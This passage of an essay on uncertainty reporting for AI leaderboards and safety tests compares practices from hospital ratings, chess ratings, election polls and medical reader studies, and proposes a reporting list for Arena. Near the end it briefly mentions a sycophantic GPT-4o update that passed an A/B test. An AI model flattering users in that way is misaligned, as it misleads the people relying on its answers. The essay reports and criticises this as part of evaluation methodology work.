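Medicare, the US health program mainly for older people, used shrinkage to steady its published death rates for small hospitals. It also labeled hospitals cautiously. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explained in *Why are death (mortality) rates for hospitals not shown in Hospital Compare* that it called a hospital better or worse than the national rate only if the hospital's whole 95% interval lay on one side of that rate. The vast majority were labeled "no different".

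Critics correctly complained that this hid bad results at small hospitals. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) studied 208,157 heart attack patients and found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated death rates at hospitals that treated few such patients. Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, found the same pattern for heart valve replacements. In the table, a ratio of 1 means as many deaths as expected for the patients treated.

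| Operations per hospital | Actual ratio for the whole group | Median hospital's ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) attribute the apparently average results of small hospitals to a mistake in the model. No single small hospital had enough deaths to contradict the assumption that it was average, but the group as a whole did. George and colleagues recommend adding up a model's predictions for a whole group and checking the total against new data.

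A committee of statisticians had already considered the complaint for Medicare in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012). The committee defended shrinkage but made it a top priority to consider pulling each hospital's estimate toward those of similar hospitals instead of the national average. It was more cautious about using the number of operations to define "similar", because that number can affect quality as well as reflect other problems.

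When Glance and colleagues pulled hospitals' estimates toward those of hospitals with similar numbers of operations, the typical ratios matched the actual ones much better. Star ratings changed for 29% of the smallest hospitals but only 9% to 11% of the rest. Medicare's cutoff of 25 cases for public reporting had therefore already prevented most of the distortion. Arena's vote minimum probably has a similar effect.

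On an AI leaderboard, where models with few votes are usually new and strong, the error would go the other way. Arena could check for this as George and colleagues did, by shrinking every model's score at its first 1,000 votes and comparing the average of those scores with the same models' average after 20,000 votes. The comparison would reveal an error in the group average even if no single model had enough votes to show it.

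Medicare's labeling rule would be dangerous for release decisions because it treats a lack of data as a sign that nothing is wrong. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 5% unsafe responses and finds 8 in 100 tests. The exact 95% interval is 3.5% to 15.2%, which includes 5%, so Medicare's rule would label the model "no different" from the limit. A safer rule approves a model only if the whole interval lies below the limit. A model with no unsafe responses in 100 tests would then pass, because the interval's upper end is 3.6%, but 50 such tests would not be enough, because the upper end is 7.1%.

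### Provisional ratings in chess

The Elo system treats every player's rating as equally precise. Glickman (2000) calls this the system's fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. A newcomer's first win against an equally rated opponent adds as many points as a veteran's thousandth. An established player also loses too many points when beaten by an underrated newcomer.

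Glickman's own system, Glicko, dates from the mid-1990s and gives each player a second number, the rating deviation (RD). This works like a standard error. For one game against an opponent whose rating is exact, the formulas are

1/new RD² = 1/old RD² + q²p(1 − p),

rating change = q × new RD² × (result − p),

where p is the expected result and q is ln 10/400, about 0.00576. A newcomer typically starts with an RD of 350. Beating an equally rated opponent adds 175 points and lowers the RD to 247. For an established player with an RD of 50, the same win adds only 7 points and leaves the RD almost unchanged.

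The deviation also grows while a player is away. The support page *How do ratings work on Chess.com* gives the reason: the site can't tell whether the player has practiced elsewhere or not played at all. In the original Glicko system, the new deviation after t months away is

√(RD² + c²t),

up to the starting value, where the organizer chooses c. If c is 35, an RD of 50 grows to about 131 after a year.

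Glicko seems to have worked. R Documentation's *glicko* page, which describes a software version, reports that Glicko typically predicts results better than Elo. That supports the rating formula but doesn't show whether players pay attention to a "provisional" label.

Arena's scale uses the same 400-point unit as chess ratings, so the two are easy to compare. One popular chess site treats a rating as provisional until its deviation falls to 110 points, which takes about ten games. Arena is already much stricter, since its minimum of 1,000 votes corresponds to a standard error of 11 points.

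Arena could still borrow the growing deviation. A model that no longer appears in battles keeps its narrow interval, because the interval depends on the number of votes, not their age. But visitors' prompts and tastes change while the model is away, even if the model itself doesn't. Widening old intervals would require an estimate of how fast scores drift. Printing the date of each model's latest vote would be simpler.

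### Election polls and their real errors

In 1948, major US polls wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. These polls had filled demographic quotas instead of sampling at random. Pollsters then moved to random sampling, which let them calculate a margin of error. Many now also disclose their sample size, how they recruited people and how they weighted the answers. The British Polling Council, founded in 2004, sets standards for these disclosures for its members.

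Election results let us test polls' margins of error. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state-level elections. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Election | Error expected from random sampling | Actual error | Results inside the 95% interval |
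|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 2.0 | 3.7 | 73% |
| Governor | 2.1 | 3.9 | 74% |
| President | 2.0 | 2.5 | 88% |

Late changes of mind probably don't explain the gap, since polls from a month before an election were about as accurate as polls from the last week. Polls for the same election had a shared error that averaged about 2 points. Averaging the polls doesn't remove this shared error, because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and make similar assumptions about who will vote.

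Larger samples don't remove non-sampling error either. If that error stayed the same in Senate polls, ten times as many respondents would lower the total error only from 3.7 points to about 3.2. For the same reason, doubling every margin is a poor general rule. A commenter on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study, pointed out that a huge online poll has a tiny stated margin but can have a large bias. Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study, agreed.

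Since 2018, the British Polling Council has required its members to publish a statement that a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of lying within 4 points of the estimate, and a 2 in 3 chance of lying within 2 points. These figures draw on the record of final polls since 2001, and the requirement followed an inquiry into the polling failure of 2015. The usual theoretical margin for a poll of 1,000 people is 3 points at 95% confidence. The council hoped the statement would discourage journalists from treating small changes as real.

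The rule led pollsters to report their uncertainty more honestly without making the polls more accurate. In the 2024 general election, most pollsters overestimated Labour's share, and the British Polling Council reports that the overestimate was the largest since 1979.

Arena could publish a similar statement from its own record, such as "9 in 10 preliminary scores were within X points of the same model's score six months later." That range would reflect selection bias and changes in who votes, which the current margins leave out. But it would not reveal any bias in who votes, because Arena can compare its scores only with more votes from its own visitors, while pollsters can compare their estimates with an election.

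### Reader studies in medical imaging

Radiologists often disagree about the same scan, so the results of a test with two or three of them may depend more on who they are than on the new device. In a reader study, several specialists typically judge the same set of scans with and without the device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, expects many companies that sell scan-reading software to run such studies. It also expects them to fix the analysis plan in advance and to use methods whose conclusions apply to readers and patients outside the study.

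In the earlier example, five raters each judged two AI models on the same 80 prompts. The 95% margin is ±0.12 for a claim about the same five raters on new prompts, because the rater term drops out of the formula, and ±0.21 for a claim about new raters on new prompts. A lead of 0.15 would therefore support only the first claim. A developer whose panel represents nurses or security experts in general needs the wider margin.

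This rule addresses small panels more directly than the others do, but the readers still know that they are in a study, and the cases they read usually include far more disease than a normal day's work. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms because it did well in tests, but large studies of routine US screening later found no gain in accuracy. Panel ratings of an AI model on hand-picked prompts may likewise fail to predict how well it works in ordinary use.

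### What AI evaluations already do

Arena has adopted most of the practices that league tables and chess could contribute. It gives an interval for every score, shows a rank spread and uses a "preliminary" label. It also discloses part of what a pollster would. It has released its ranking software and a fraction of its votes, and has logged changes in method since July 2025. Its policy explains how it picks opponents: every battle includes at least one public model, at least 20% of battles involve only public models, and new or leading models may appear more often. To have a score listed before a model's release, a developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. The policy does not require Arena to state how many people voted on a model or how many versions the developer tested.

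Anthropic's system cards are less consistent. They describe who took part in staff surveys and expert trials, as a pollster would. But Anthropic set a decision rule in advance for its Opus 4.5 survey and none for Opus 4.6, and it changed the limit for its virus trial between models. Fixing the analysis plan first, as device makers do, would have prevented both problems.

Official guidance comes closest to reader studies. The hierarchical methods from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute support claims about new questions but not new raters, because they were designed for tests with fixed answers.

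Most AI researchers have lagged far behind these standards. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 AI benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. About 17% drew any of their questions at random, and 12% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, and practice may have improved since. Only 13% of the benchmarks used human ratings, so the review is weak evidence about rating studies in particular.

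### A reporting list for one leaderboard entry

The table applies a short list of the most useful rules from the four fields to the model that led Arena's text leaderboard in mid-November 2026 with a score of 1526 ± 10.

| Item | What Arena reports for the leader |
|---|---|
| Raters: number and selection | Number missing; visitors come by their own choice |
| Prompts: number and selection | Number missing; visitors write their own |
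| Votes: number and selection | 4,273; Arena publishes its rules for pairing models and filtering votes |
| Versions tested before release | Missing |
| Stopping rule | At least 1,000 votes and a score that "stabilizes", with no definition |
| Interval for the rank | First to third |
| Decision threshold set in advance | Arena separates two models only if their intervals don't overlap |

Some of the missing items matter more than others. Since most Arena visitors cast few votes, the 4,273 votes probably come from well over a thousand people and involve about as many prompts. Publishing the exact numbers would confirm this but probably wouldn't change the margin much. On a recruited panel, where five people might supply every rating, the number of raters would be the most important item on the list.

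The number of versions tested matters most for the November leader. If the developer had picked this model from ten equally good versions with 4,273 votes each, and Arena had used no fresh votes, the model's score would be about 8 points too high on average, twice its lead over the second model. Arena runs the private tests, so it could count the versions itself and add the footnote that Willison proposed. It could also easily fix the stopping rule by setting the number of votes in advance.

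The last item matters more for a release decision than for a leaderboard. Before the test, a developer should state how many failures, or how many worried experts, would stop the release, and which interval it will compare with that limit. Otherwise, it can choose a limit that the results already meet.

### Costs and objections

Reporting these items costs little, but collecting enough data to make the results look good is expensive. Reducing the November leader's margin from ±10 to ±5 would take about 18,500 votes, more than four times as many as it had. Experts cost much more than website visitors, and a reader study needs each expert to judge many cases. A small developer may not be able to afford a panel large enough to support a claim about raters in general. It can still publish the result with a wide margin or limit its claim to the people it asked.

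Waiting for more data can also make a ranking useless. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter noted that when schools' results are adjusted for earlier exams, parents have to judge a school by students who started at least three years before their own child. AI companies replace their models much faster than that, so an early score labeled "preliminary" is more useful than a precise score for a model that few people still use.

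People can also game the reported figures. After New York began adjusting surgeons' death rates for patients' illnesses, the share of patients with reported heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Recording more illness raises the expected number of deaths, which makes a surgeon look better. Developers could run their trials on another platform and report a single version to Arena. The count would then miss those trials, but the selection bias in Arena's scores comes from the tests run on Arena itself.

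Many readers will ignore the intervals. Marshall and Spiegelhalter observed that the official bodies generally avoided ranking clinics, but newspapers almost always ranked them anyway. Arena made this problem worse when it replaced shared ranks with unique ones, because someone who reads only the rank column now sees a single winner. It could bring back shared ranks without collecting more votes.

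Finally, an evaluation can report everything on the list and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update could have met every reporting rule, and the update would still have passed. Bean and colleagues begin their checklist with a precise definition of what a benchmark is supposed to measure, but only 53% of the papers they reviewed gave evidence that the benchmark measured it. Arena could briefly define its main leaderboard as a measure of which response visitors prefer on the prompts they happen to bring. A buyer who needs accurate medical answers, or a regulator who needs to know whether a model is safe, could then see that the score doesn't measure what they need.
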